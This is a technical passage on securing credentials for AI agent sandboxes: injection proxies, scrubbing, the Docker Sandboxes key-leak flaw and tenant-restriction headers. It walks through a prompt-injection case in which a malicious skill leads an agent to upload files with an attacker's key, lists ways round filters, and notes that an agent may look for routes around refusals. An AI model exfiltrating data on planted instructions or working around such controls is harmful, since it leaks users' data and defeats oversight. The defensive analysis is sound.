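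For calls to LangSmith's own API, customers can give a sandbox a short list of permissions, which LangSmith checks against the caller's current permissions on every request. With most outside services, permissions can be only as narrow as the service's own keys allow, but the proxy can limit access further by attaching the credential only to requests that match set conditions. In Tuttle's example, the proxy attaches the credential only when generated code submits results to one part of an API, so the code can't read anything else from that API.

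An attacker's credential can also get through the proxy if no rule overwrites it. In the Files API attack, the agent uploaded a document with the attacker's key. If a rule had overwritten the header containing that key with the user's key on every request to api.anthropic.com, Anthropic would have stored the document in the user's own account. If the rule had applied only to requests to the model, the upload would not have matched it and would have gone out with the attacker's key. Vercel warns customers that conditions select which requests a rule changes but do not block the others.

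Overwriting one header is also not enough if the service accepts credentials in several places. Nous Research lists two for Google's Gemini models, the x-goog-api-key header and a key parameter in the web address. A rule that replaces only the header leaves a key in the address untouched. Injection was designed to protect the user's secret, so a proxy has to do more to block an attacker's key.

### When a reply contains the secret

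After the proxy injects the real key into a request, the service might send the key back. Some services repeat the request's headers in error messages, and others have a test page that returns whatever it receives. The agent can then read the key in the reply and copy it. Some proxies therefore search each reply for the key and remove it, which is called response scrubbing.

Permit's *Security* page explains that its proxy searches the reply's headers and body for the exact secret and several encoded forms, including base64 and lowercase hexadecimal. Scrubbing is on by default, but Permit describes it as best-effort. The proxy compares bytes, so it misses a secret that the service returns in different letter case or with certain JSON escapes. It can't search compressed replies, so it withholds them entirely. An administrator can let compressed replies through by turning off scrubbing for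 a particular credential, but the agent will then see any secret they contain.

For custom secrets, Docker's proxy recognises JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64 forms. It does not inspect WebSocket messages or recognise a secret that a service has split across several fields. If a reply is partial or uses an encoding the proxy cannot read, the proxy returns an error instead. Docker also warns that masking can change a reply's format enough that the program can't read it.

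An agent may be able to get around these filters by getting a service to transform text, since neither filter recognises every transformation. Limiting which requests carry the secret is more reliable. If the proxy adds a key only to requests for the two or three paths the agent needs, a test page elsewhere on the same host never receives it.

Sign-in replies need separate handling because they are supposed to contain a secret. OAuth, a common way for a user to grant a program access to an account, ends with the service returning a token to the program. Docker's proxy normally keeps this token on the host and gives the sandbox a stand-in, but a kit can set the passthrough option to send the real token into the sandbox.

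### Removing access before untrusted code runs

Many tasks need a credential only at the start. An agent may need GitHub access to clone a private repository, for example, but not to run the code. In Vercel's example, the firewall injects a GitHub token while the sandbox clones repositories and downloads data, and the customer then blocks all network access before running untrusted code. Cloudflare shows the same sequence, with one handler that allows GitHub and npm during setup and another that refuses every web request afterwards.

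A Docker kit can declare a credential for installation only, and the proxy stops injecting it before the agent starts. However, if any credential for the running agent targets the same host, even under a different service name, that host remains available for injection. If a kit declares the same service for both phases, Docker uses the running agent's settings in both.

Installing npm packages during setup can run scripts from those packages, which may be able to read any credential available at the time. It is safer to clone the private repository first, remove the credential and then install the packages, unless the packages are private too.

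Removing a rule may not affect connections that are already open. On Cloudflare, the next request on an existing connection uses the new handler, but Permit's proxy applies new rules only to new connections. A program that opened a connection during setup and kept it open could therefore continue to use the old rules. An operator can prevent this by ending setup programs before untrusted code starts.

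Updating a rule can also remove other protections by accident. GitHub App tokens are short-lived, so an application that reuses a LangSmith sandbox has to send the proxy a new one for each run. LangChain warns that this update replaces the entire proxy configuration. If the application sends only the new token, it deletes the sandbox's host allowlist. Without an allowlist, LangSmith by default lets the sandbox reach any public host name on any TCP port. Organisations on LangChain's restricted network policy, the default for those without an Enterprise plan, would still have the restrictions LangChain manages.

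### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

If a proxy doesn't enforce the link between a secret and its hosts, an attacker may be able to obtain the secret. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found such a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, where a kit that a developer had approved once could send the developer's real API key to an attacker after a later update. Endor Labs published *CVE-2026-136998*, named after the flaw's number in the public register of vulnerabilities, on 30 November 2026. Docker fixed the flaw the same day in version 0.55.0.

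When a developer approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker saved the name of the service and the hosts the developer had agreed to. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy never used that list. It checked only that an approval existed for the service, then sent the key to whatever hosts the current version of the kit named. Kennedy approved a test kit that listed only api.anthropic.com, then replaced it with a version that named a test server. The next time a sandbox started, Docker did not ask for new approval, and the proxy sent a dummy key to the test server. The approval remained even after Kennedy deleted the sandbox.

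The host allowlist did not protect the key, because a malicious kit could add its own server to the list without asking the user. The log did little to reveal the theft, because it recorded that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key to it. Docker Sandboxes makes secrets available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so the stolen key would usually be the one the developer used in all their sandboxes.

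The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0, released on 15 September, until the fix. No one had reported an attack by 1 December. Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 on an older version of the standard severity scale and 6.9 on a newer one. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) gives Docker's rating on the newer scale as 5.6. The ratings differ partly because they don't all count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. The flaw was harder to exploit than one that anyone can attack over the network, because the developer had to approve the malicious kit's service and later start the changed version.

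Docker's earlier documentation was inconsistent about whether approval of a credential covered only specific hosts. Docker wrote that its software would ask again if a kit requested hosts the approval did not cover, but also that the presence of an entry was enough to authorise the credential. Kits in an older format needed no approval. According to the current page, every kit that does not come with the product needs approval, and the approved list controls where the proxy can send the key.

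The list of hosts that may receive a secret is as much a part of security policy as the host allowlist. If someone other than the developer can change it, as a kit's author could here, the developer has to approve each new host before the proxy sends it anything. The proxy also has to check the approved list on every request. Recording consent at the start, as Docker did, isn't enough. Pinning a kit to an exact version would have prevented the silent replacement, but the developer would then have to review and adopt each update.

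Requiring approval makes unattended runs less convenient, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. If no approval exists, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential and prints a warning if the kit marks it as required. The task may then fail, but the credential stays on the host.

### Tokens that only their owner can use

The attacker's server in the Docker case could have used the key because the key was a bearer credential. Some services instead issue sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key. Two OAuth specifications describe how to do this.

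The first, RFC 9449, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program that will use the token creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public key in a signed message when it asks for a token. The login server ties the token to that public key. For each later request, the program signs a new message, called a proof, containing the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature against the public key and the other details against the request. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof. A thief who copies a whole request can reuse its proof only for a short time and only for the same method and address, and a service that remembers the identifiers can reject the reused proof.

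RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which both the program and the service present certificates when the program opens an encrypted connection. The program must prove that it holds its certificate's private key. The login server ties the token to that certificate's fingerprint, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

With either method, malicious code can copy the private key along with the token if the key is in a file in the sandbox. If the proxy holds the key instead, it can sign each request just as it would inject an API key. With mutual TLS, an intercepting proxy has to hold the key, because it opens its own connection to the service and the sandbox's certificate never reaches the service. If Docker's proxy had been signing DPoP proofs, the attacker's server would have received a token and a proof for that server's own address, and the real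 service would have rejected both. However, the service has to support these tokens, and a plain API key has no private key for the proxy to sign with.

Sender-constrained tokens would not have stopped the Files API attack, because the attacker owned the account and didn't need to steal access to it. The attacker can request a DPoP token in the normal way and put the token and its private key in the hidden instructions. The agent's code can then sign valid proofs, and the service will treat the upload as a legitimate customer's. The attacker could also supply a certificate and its key for mutual TLS, though an intercepting proxy would happen to block that version by not passing the certificate on.

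### Where injection is difficult

Some services never receive the secret itself. Callers to Amazon's cloud, for example, use a secret key to sign parts of each request. A proxy that only swaps text cannot create a valid signature. Nous Research therefore leaves real Amazon credentials in the sandbox, along with the files that Google's cloud uses to issue tokens, and warns users that its protection does not cover these credentials. LangChain instead gives the sandbox fake Amazon keys, discards the signature they produce and signs the request again outside the sandbox. For Google, its proxy requests a token itself. This works with Google's command-line tool and direct requests, but not with Google's standard programming libraries, which look for credentials elsewhere and find none.

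Some programs refuse to start without a key, and a placeholder usually satisfies them. Others check that the key has the right format. For these, Docker lets developers choose the placeholder for a custom secret, so it can resemble a real key.

Credential injection is harder for databases because they generally do not use HTTP. Vercel ignores injection rules on Postgres connections, and LangSmith passes database traffic through unchanged. Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic* limits handlers to web traffic on the two standard ports. So an agent that connects directly to a database normally needs a real password in the sandbox. The developer can restrict that password's account, or put a small web service in front of the database and inject a credential for the service instead.

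The proxy is also one more service to run and protect. By default, a Hermes sandbox will not start unless the proxy is running. A user can change this setting to keep working without the proxy, but the sandbox then receives the real keys. If the keys come from the password manager Bitwarden, the proxy picks up a changed key only when it restarts. LangSmith can fetch credentials from a customer's own server when a request is made, which suits tokens that expire quickly. If that server fails, the agent's request fails too.

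The secret store becomes a more valuable target because it may hold keys for many agents. Permit's gateway saves credentials unencrypted unless an administrator turns on encryption, and its *Security* page tells customers to turn it on before storing production keys. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker keeps secrets in an ordinary file that any program with read permission can copy. Injection protects the keys from code in the sandbox, but a developer who runs an agent on the same machine outside any sandbox may still expose that file.

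## How does a proxy refuse an attacker's API key?

A proxy that can read a request can compare the request's credential with the expected one. Anthropic used this check to close the Files API route. It gives each Cowork virtual machine a session token, which is a credential for that session alone. An intercepting proxy passes requests to api.anthropic.com only if they carry that token. If hidden instructions make the agent use the attacker's key to upload a file, the proxy rejects the upload. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address for the caller.

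The user's login stays in the password store on the user's computer. The session token has narrower permissions than that login, and Anthropic can revoke it separately. These limits matter because the proxy's check does not protect the token. Software in the virtual machine has to send the token, so code that the agent writes can probably read it. Cowork's proxy tunnelled traffic to GitHub and npm without decrypting it, so it would not have detected the token being sent to either one. A thief could then use the user's account, within the token's permissions, while the token stayed valid.

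### Why the check runs on the user's side

Anthropic's servers could not have made this comparison because, in Anthropic's words, "only the VM knows provenance". A Cowork request looks the same as any other API customer's request, so the servers can identify the key's owner but cannot detect that the request began in someone else's session.

That is a good reason not to put the check on Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't justify putting it inside the virtual machine, because a proxy elsewhere on the user's computer could also identify where the request came from. Anthropic nevertheless says the proxy is inside the virtual machine, and InfoQ (2026) repeats this. Pluto Security says it is on the host, meaning the user's computer outside the virtual machine. Pluto also describes programs inside the virtual machine that forward traffic to the host, where another proxy enforces the allowlist,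 so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same chain.

The location matters if code in the virtual machine gains root, full control of its operating system. The agent's commands normally run as an ordinary user. But coworkd, a service inside the machine, runs as root with several of Linux's usual protections turned off, and Pluto found no firewall rules inside the machine, so a flaw in coworkd might be enough to give that code root.

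If the proxy runs inside the sandbox, code with root there could change the proxy's rule or bypass the proxy and reach the filter on the host directly. For traffic to Anthropic, that filter checks only the hostname, so it would allow an upload that uses the attacker's key. If the proxy runs on the host, code with root in the sandbox could still read the session token but could not change the rule, so the proxy would keep refusing other keys.

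Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate from outside the machine and would still hold if an agent had root. Anthropic keeps the other four minimal because the outer layers provide most of the protection. That reasoning is weaker for this leak, because the outer layer here is only a host allowlist.

Anthropic's cloud products cannot rely on the agent lacking root access, because they give it root from the start. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) found that commands in Managed Agents run as root, with the proxy outside the container. derivai also found root access in Claude Tag, where a small local proxy sends traffic to a gateway that decrypts it and applies the policy. Code with root might tamper with the local proxy, but its requests would still have to go through the gateway. Neither set of tests shows whether these products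 refuse other customers' Anthropic keys, as Cowork does.

### Four ways to treat a credential

A proxy that checks only the host ignores the credential. simedw points out that allowing api.anthropic.com this way also allows "every credential". A product that injects credentials can fall back to this behaviour without the operator noticing. For example, 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a proxy for agent sandboxes that looks for a stored credential matching the request's host. If it finds none, it passes the request through unchanged, including any key the agent supplied.

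Another option is for the proxy to inject the session credential only if the request has none. This helps programs that start without a key, but it leaves an attacker's key in place. Replacing placeholders has the same weakness, because an attacker's key is not a placeholder.

An overwriting proxy puts the session credential in the expected header, replacing anything the agent wrote there. Vercel and Docker do this for HTTPS requests to the hosts a customer or kit has listed. According to iron-proxy's *Changelog*, one mode of iron-proxy, the open-source program behind Nous Research's credential injection, also sets the header on every request that matches the rule.

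A proxy can refuse an attacker's API key by checking each request for the expected credential and returning an error if it is missing. Cowork's proxy works this way, and iron-proxy has a similar check in a setting called "require". When the setting is on, iron-proxy returns a 403 Forbidden error for any request to the configured host that lacks the session's placeholder. According to the changelog, this is meant to stop code in the sandbox from using alternative credentials. The setting is off by default, so a user who only sets up placeholders protects their own key but doesn't block an attacker's. A stolen placeholder is useless without the proxy, unlike a stolen Cowork token.

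The table shows where an upload ends up under each policy. It assumes a proxy that checks only the header where the user's software normally puts its key, and a service that also accepts credentials in other places.

| What the upload carries | Host only | Inject if absent | Overwrite | Compare and reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session credential in the expected header | User's account | User's account | User's account | User's account |
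| Foreign key in the expected header | Attacker's account | Attacker's account | User's account | Refused |
| Foreign key in a second accepted header | Attacker's account | Two keys arrive, and the result depends on the service | Two keys arrive, and the result depends on the service | Refused |
| Foreign credential in the query string, path or body | Attacker's account | Two credentials arrive, and the result depends on the service | Two credentials arrive, and the result depends on the service | Refused |
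| Upload link signed by the attacker | Attacker's storage | Attacker's storage or an error | Attacker's storage or an error | Refused |
| No credential | An error, or an anonymous upload | User's account | User's account | Refused |

Comparing and rejecting may work less well in practice than in the table, because no request in the table carries both the session credential and a foreign one. The "require" setting tests only whether the placeholder is present. When iron-proxy introduced the setting, the proxy could find the placeholder in a header, the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark) or the body, so a request could pass with the placeholder in one place and a foreign key in another. iron-proxy no longer searches the query string by default, so there are fewer places where the placeholder can satisfy the test. A stricter rule would require the session credential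 in one exact place and refuse any request with a credential anywhere else. Anthropic's description of Cowork's proxy does not cover requests with two keys.

### The places a credential can sit

Some well-known services accept keys in more than one header. Nous Research lists two for Anthropic's API, x-api-key and Authorization, and two for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, api-key and Authorization. Both of Anthropic's headers are in ordinary use. Claude Code has a separate environment variable for the credential sent in each, and Anthropic tells users who connect through a company gateway to pick the one that fits. A proxy that handles only one header leaves the other open to an attacker's key. For example, simedw's short sample code for mitmproxy replaces x-api-key but does not change Authorization.

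If a request contains two API keys, the service's precedence rules determine which account receives the data. An operator can test these rules by sending a request with test keys from two accounts and checking which account records it, but the service may later change them. It is safer for the proxy to remove every credential the agent supplied before adding the right one, as NVIDIA (2026) describes OpenShell doing for requests to language models.

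Some services put the credential in the web address. Telegram, a messaging service, puts a bot's token in the path of each request, so an attacker could supply their own bot's token. A rule that compares only headers would miss it. iron-proxy can look for its placeholder in the path and refuse requests that lack it. Path searching is off by default because paths often end up in access logs, along with any token they contain.

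Credentials can also be in the request body. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes a proxy that replaces placeholders and lets users name a single body field that holds the credential, such as `client_secret`. Programs send a field of that name when they sign in to some services through OAuth, so sign-in hosts need a rule too. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could log in to the attacker's account and receive a fresh token. To check a body field, the proxy has to hold and parse the body before forwarding the request, which takes memory and time if the body contains a large file.

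Signed upload links are harder to handle. The owner of a storage account can create a link that lets anyone who has it upload a file for a limited time. The link's query string contains a cryptographic signature that grants permission, so the upload needs no key in a header. An attacker can create such a link for their own storage and include it in the hidden instructions. The link works if its host is on the allowlist, which is likely with an entry as broad as *.amazonaws.com.

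The proxy cannot swap the user's credential into a signed link, just as it cannot with Amazon's signed requests. If it adds the session credential in a header, the service may accept the link's signature anyway or reject the request because the credentials conflict. Links for Amazon's storage include a public identifier for the key that signed them. A proxy could compare this identifier with the user's, although temporary keys have new identifiers each time. It could also read the service's replies, record which links the service issued to this session and refuse all others. Refusing every signed link is simpler, but it would block ordinary large uploads to services that use these links for them.

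For these reasons an operator cannot use one comparison for every host. Even the same token can arrive in different forms. Git, the version-control program, usually sends a GitHub token as a password, joined to a user name and encoded in base64, while a program that calls GitHub's API can send it as plain text. The proxy has to decode the base64 form before comparing the token. If tokens expire, the proxy must also get each new value, or it will start refusing legitimate requests. A placeholder avoids this because it can stay the same when the real token changes.

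A check also applies only to requests that match its rule, so Vercel advises customers to leave conditions off any rule they rely on as a safeguard. A credential rule should cover every path on the host, including paths the agent is not expected to use.

### Overwriting hides the attack

If a proxy had overwritten the attacker's key in PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker would have received nothing. But Anthropic's servers would have reported a successful upload to the user's own account, and the user would probably not have noticed the attack. The malicious skill would still be in the folder and could trigger a different attack next time. Colleagues with access to the workspace might also be able to use the uploaded document, which could matter if it was confidential within the company. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful,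 authorised request. Overwriting the key produces the same kind of log entry, even though it stops the leak.

A proxy that rejected the upload would have returned an error and could have logged the attempt. That record is strong evidence of an attack, because legitimate software rarely sends a key from an unknown account. It may also help identify the attacker, since the service can look up the key's owner. iron-proxy can copy chosen headers, including Authorization, into its audit log. This would give an investigator the rejected key, but the log might also contain users' own keys, so the operator would have to restrict access to it.

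A record of refusals is of little use if nobody sees it. Companies often run monitoring software on employees' computers, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards and acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Claude Tag's network log is more useful for an investigation. derivai found that it records the Slack user, channel, thread and session behind each request, and the reason for each refusal, such as a host that is not on the list. A separate refusal reason for foreign credentials would let an administrator pick out a probable attack among many harmless mistakes.

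When the proxy rejects a request, the agent also sees that it failed and may look for another route. According to Anthropic, more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. If a foreign key appears, an operator could pause the session until someone has checked what the agent read.

A proxy can also combine the policies by comparing the key, raising an alert and then overwriting the key. This suits an unattended job that should keep running, but it is safe only if the user's account is private, because the data will end up there.

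### Package registries and code hosts

npm's public registry is not a private place. If an agent tries to publish stolen data there and the proxy overwrites the attacker's token with the user's, the package appears under the user's name, and the attacker can download it like anyone else. The leak still succeeds, and now it looks like the user's doing.

Installing public packages normally requires no credential, but publishing them does. So if a sandbox only installs public packages, the proxy can refuse every registry request that carries a credential, without checking whose it is. Companies with private packages need an exception, preferably for a read-only token. The proxy still has to decrypt registry traffic to detect the credential.

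Publishing to PyPI, the main Python registry, is easier to restrict because package authors normally upload through a separate host, upload.pypi.org. derivai's copy of Claude Tag's allowlist includes PyPI's download hosts but not its upload host, so the host rule alone should block normal uploads. The list also includes registry.npmjs.org, which npm uses for both installing and publishing.

Code hosts are harder to handle because agents often have good reasons to send data to them. A coding agent may need to fetch a private repository and push its changes back, so the proxy has to accept the session's own credential and refuse all others.

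In Claude Tag's virtual machine, git's settings redirect github.com addresses to a local relay, which adds the session's identity and serves only repositories attached to that session. An agent with root could change those settings, but that probably wouldn't be enough to get around the restriction. derivai's log also shows a GitHub handler, separate from the general host rules, that refused a clone of a public sample repository and some calls to GitHub's API.

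This arrangement blocks some harmless work. When derivai asked for a copy of the Linux kernel's public repository, the relay refused because nobody had attached that repository to the session. Programmers often use public code for examples, so users may run into this frequently.

### When the other account is legitimate

The proxy cannot tell a user's second key from an attacker's unless somebody has registered the user's key. Many people have more than one account on a service, such as a consultant who uses one GitHub account for a client and another for personal projects. A developer may also ask an agent to write a program that calls Anthropic's API and test it with the developer's own key. Cowork's rule, as Anthropic describes it, would block that test because the key is not the session token.

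Overwriting lets the developer's test run but makes the result misleading. The proxy replaces the key under test with the session credential, so the program appears to work even if the developer's key has expired or has a typo. The developer may not discover the problem until the program runs outside the sandbox. The usage also goes to the wrong account.

A proxy can let users register extra credentials, each with its own placeholder, as in LangSmith's example with two accounts on one service. It can then refuse everything else, including a raw key. Choosing between accounts is harder with 21st.dev's proxy, which goes through a session's credential stores in a fixed order and uses the first credential that matches the host. A user with two accounts on the same host would have to change the order or start another session to use the other one.

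Docker lets a developer store a secret for one sandbox or for all of them. A secret for one sandbox takes effect immediately, even if the sandbox is running, whereas a global secret applies only to sandboxes created later. Credentials for container image registries have separate settings. By default, only Docker's own tool on the host can use them, but the developer can extend access to one sandbox or to all of them if agents need to publish images. Docker recommends the narrower scope, which keeps the registry credential away from sessions that don't need it.

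Keys have to be registered outside the sandbox. If the agent could register them, an attacker could use hidden instructions to make it register the attacker's key. When the proxy refuses a key, it could ask the user to approve it, but this prompt would be useful only if it showed the name of the account the key belongs to. The proxy would have to get that name from the service, and not every service offers a way to look it up. Even with the name shown, a user who had been tricked into pasting an attacker's instructions might approve the account. A company can reduce this risk by letting only administrators register keys, but its developers then have to wait for an administrator before they can test a new one.

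Clear error messages would save some of that time. When code in Managed Agents requests a forbidden host, the proxy returns an error that includes "host_not_allowed". With a similar message for credentials, a developer would know that the proxy had refused the key and that the key had never reached the service. The form of a refusal can also matter to the program that receives it. V7 found that Claude Code makes two requests at startup, one to Anthropic's API and one to GitHub, and can hang if the replies are not in the expected form. V7's proxy now immediately answers both with a 404, the standard code for a missing page. Before turning on a rule that rejects requests, an operator needs to run each program the agent uses and look for calls like these, since some may legitimately carry no key.

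## Can the service itself limit which accounts are used?

A tenant restriction combines the customer's proxy's information about where a request came from with the service's record of who owns the key. The proxy adds a header to each outgoing request, naming the organisations whose accounts people may use from that network, and the service refuses requests from any other account.

Companies first adopted these restrictions to keep employees off personal accounts. A company that uses Google Workspace has to allow Google's hosts, but an employee can then sign in to a personal Gmail account on those hosts and send documents there. Cloudflare's *Modify HTTP request headers in Gateway*, a guide to Cloudflare's filtering proxy for offices, uses this example and gives the header names for Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Slack, Dropbox, ChatGPT and Claude. An agent that has picked up an attacker's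 key poses the same problem, because it too sends a credential from outside the company to an approved host.

### Anthropic's header

Anthropic gives every organisation that uses Claude an identifier. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains that an administrator copies this identifier from the settings page and has the company's proxy write it into a header called `anthropic-allowed-org-ids`. The proxy adds the header to requests for claude.ai, api.anthropic.com and two other Anthropic domains. If a request comes from an organisation not listed in the header, Anthropic returns a 403 error with the code `tenant_restriction_violation`. The rule applies to people using the website or desktop app and to programs that present API keys or OAuth tokens.

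This should stop the Files API attack. The agent's upload would arrive with the attacker's key and a header naming only the user's organisation. Anthropic's servers would refuse the file because the key belongs to a different organisation. Where the agent puts the key in the request is a problem for proxies that compare credentials, but it shouldn't matter here because the service checks the account it has authenticated.

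A list can name up to 500 organisations, spread over up to ten header lines. The first line gives the number of lines, and Anthropic rejects the request with a 400 error if one is missing. A proxy that drops part of a long list therefore causes a visible failure.

The proxy must overwrite any copy of the header that the request already contains. Anthropic warns in its instructions for Claude for Government, its separate service for public agencies, that if the proxy only appends its own value, the server may receive both. Depending on how the proxy merges the values, either the request fails or the client gets around the restriction. The administrator may not notice this mistake, because requests that arrive without the header still work. The mistake is easy to make in Cloudflare's proxy, where "Add" keeps an existing value and puts the new one beside it, while "Overwrite" replaces it. An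 agent that writes code can forge the header in one line, whereas an office worker would need a browser extension or similar tool.

Anthropic describes a test of whether the proxy replaces a header set by the client. The administrator sets the proxy's list to an organisation the company does not own, then sends a request that already carries the header with the company's real identifier. A 403 error means the proxy's value replaced the client's. A 400 error means both headers reached the server, and a successful reply means the server accepted the client's value.

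Anthropic applies no restriction to a request without the header, so the control works only on traffic that passes through the proxy that adds it. An agent's requests don't pass through the company's office proxy if its sandbox runs in someone else's cloud, and most Cowork sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud. Whoever runs the egress proxy for those sandboxes would have to add the header to their uploads.

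Operators who build their own agents may already be able to set the tenant header, because Vercel's and Cloudflare's credential injection tools can set a header on every request to api.anthropic.com. The tenant header is simpler to handle than a key because it is not a secret. It can only narrow access, so anyone who copies it gains nothing.

### OpenAI's header

OpenAI's equivalent is the `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` header, which lists the ChatGPT workspaces that people may use from a network. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT silently hides every other workspace, including the user's personal one, and returns a 403 error only if the user has no permitted workspace. The header does not cover use of ChatGPT without an account, so administrators also have to block a separate group of web addresses.

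OpenAI tells administrators to apply the header only to chatgpt.com. Programs call OpenAI's API at a different host, so the header, as documented, does not stop an agent from sending data there with an attacker's API key. It works much better for its original purpose of keeping employees out of personal workspaces than for restricting agents.

OpenAI lets API customers list the network addresses from which their own keys will work, for a whole organisation or a single project, and rejects requests from anywhere else. This limits the damage if someone steals a key from a sandbox. Like the address limits on Anthropic's keys, it can't stop a sandbox from using an attacker's key, because the attacker controls that key's settings.

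### A check at sign-in or on every request

The protection that Microsoft's tenant restrictions provide depends on when the check happens. A program that uses Microsoft's business services normally signs in through the Entra ID service, receives an access token, and then presents that token with each request for data. Microsoft uses the term "authentication plane protection" for a check at sign-in and "data plane protection" for a check on the later requests.

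In the first version of Microsoft's control, the proxy's header listed the permitted tenants, so the header's maximum length limited how many a company could name. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes the second version, in which the header contains only the company's tenant identifier and a policy identifier. The policy is stored in Microsoft's cloud and can distinguish between users, groups and applications. The proxy adds the header to requests for four sign-in hosts, including login.microsoftonline.com. If someone on the company's network tries to sign in to an unapproved tenant, Entra ID looks up the policy and refuses the sign-in.

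A company that relies on a proxy to add this header gets only the check at sign-in. Microsoft's *Understand and test Universal Tenant Restrictions* describes how an attacker can get around that check. Anyone can create a Microsoft 365 tenant with a trial licence. The attacker signs in to that tenant from a personal computer, where no proxy adds the header, and receives a valid access token. Someone then copies the token to a device on the company's network and uses it to send data to the attacker's tenant. No sign-in takes place on the company's network, so Entra ID does not apply the policy. Microsoft calls this token infiltration, and Bley (2024), a product manager there, acknowledged that it can bypass the header a corporate proxy injects.

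An attacker's API key is another credential obtained elsewhere. In the PromptArmor demonstration, the attacker created the key before the user opened Cowork, and it reached the sandbox inside a file. The agent never signed in to anything, so even a strict sign-in policy would not have applied. A static API key is also more convenient for the attacker than a Microsoft access token, because the key usually works until its owner revokes it, while the token would have to be unexpired when the agent read the instructions.

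The sign-in check does help if the attacker supplies an application's name and password instead of a finished token. Code in the sandbox would then have to sign in through the company's proxy, and Microsoft would block the attempt. However, Entra ID records the blocked attempt only in the attacker's tenant, where the attacker could see it. The company would have to find it in its proxy's records.

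Microsoft's universal tenant restrictions also check the later requests, and they do not need the company's own proxy. Client software on each device, or a connection from the company's network, sends traffic through a Microsoft service called Global Secure Access (GSA). This service adds the policy information to sign-ins and to requests for Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs read and write Microsoft 365 data. Entradiff's *Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, includes Microsoft's newer explanation that Graph blocks the copied token because it was "not acquired from a trusted GSA network". Microsoft's instructions for testing the feature show an error message for a request that has the policy header but whose token lacks a particular field. This suggests that Entra ID marks the tokens it issues under a policy, and that Graph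 requires the mark whenever a request carries the header.

This protection on data requests covers only Graph. Microsoft says it doesn't cover an Entra ID token copied from a home computer and used with another company's application, such as Slack. A preview feature for managed Windows devices also covers Teams, SharePoint and Exchange, but it doesn't protect Chrome, Firefox or programs built on .NET, and it would not help in a Linux sandbox.

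A proxy's sign-in header does not block anonymous access, because nobody signs in. An attacker can therefore share a SharePoint folder with anyone who has the link, and the header will not stop an agent from using it. Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether universal tenant restrictions close this gap. The testing guide describes anonymous sharing as something they can block, but Entradiff shows that in July 2026 Microsoft removed a note stating that they could not. An operator who depends on this protection should test it with an anonymously shared folder in an unapproved tenant.

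GitHub checks each request to enforce its enterprise access restriction, which became generally available in September 2025. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) describes the restriction as covering the website and API. A month later, *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) added git traffic to that description and announced an increase in the limit from one permitted enterprise to 20.

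The header on a GitHub request names the enterprises whose members may use the service from that network. GitHub rejects any request that carries a personal access token from an account outside those enterprises, wherever the user obtained the token. If someone signs in to an app at home with a private account and then brings the laptop to the office, the app's tokens stop working and can't be renewed there. A GitHub token that an attacker includes in hidden instructions should fail for the same reason.

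GitHub lets installation tokens, which identify an app instead of a person, read outside the permitted enterprises but not write. It also lets anyone read public repositories without signing in. Both exceptions are useful for agents, which often need public code.

The restriction does not cover git over SSH, because a web proxy cannot add a header to SSH traffic. GitHub advises blocking SSH altogether, including its alternative SSH host, ssh.github.com. An operator should also test hosts that GitHub does not list as supported. The list includes github.com and api.github.com but does not name gist.github.com, where people publish snippets.

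When GitHub refuses a request, it records the event in the company's audit log. The entry leaves out the account's name for privacy, but it can include the network address. An investigator can then look for the matching request in the proxy's records.

| Control | What the service checks | A foreign key or token obtained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's header | Web and app access, API keys and OAuth tokens | Refused |
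| OpenAI's header | Access to chatgpt.com | API keys not covered |
| Microsoft's header, added by a proxy | Sign-ins | Accepted until it expires |
| Microsoft's universal restrictions | Sign-ins and requests to Graph | Refused by Graph, but not by other companies' applications |
| GitHub's header | Web, API and git requests over HTTPS | Refused, apart from some reading |

### Whose identity and whose storage

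An upload to Anthropic's Files API goes to the workspace that owns the key, so checking the key's owner also shows where the file will go. Cloud storage is different, because the owner of a bucket can let other people's accounts write to it. An agent could upload a document to an attacker's bucket using the user's own credential, correctly injected by the proxy, and comparing credentials would not detect it.

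Amazon Web Services (AWS) addresses this with a data perimeter, which *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes as a way to help ensure that only trusted identities use trusted resources from expected networks. An identity is the user or program that makes a request, and a resource is what the request acts on, such as a storage bucket. By default, a company trusts the identities and resources in its own AWS accounts, and AWS services acting on its behalf.

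Companies can apply these rules at a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a company's network and an AWS service. The company attaches a policy to the endpoint, and AWS checks each request through the endpoint against that policy. The policy can test `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, the organisation that the caller's identity belongs to, and `aws:ResourceOrgID`, the organisation that owns the resource. The table shows what happens when a policy requires one or the other to match the company's own organisation.

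| | Company's own resource | Foreign resource |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's own identity** | Both conditions allow it | `aws:PrincipalOrgID` allows it, `aws:ResourceOrgID` refuses it |
| **Foreign identity** | `aws:PrincipalOrgID` refuses it, `aws:ResourceOrgID` allows it | Both conditions refuse it |

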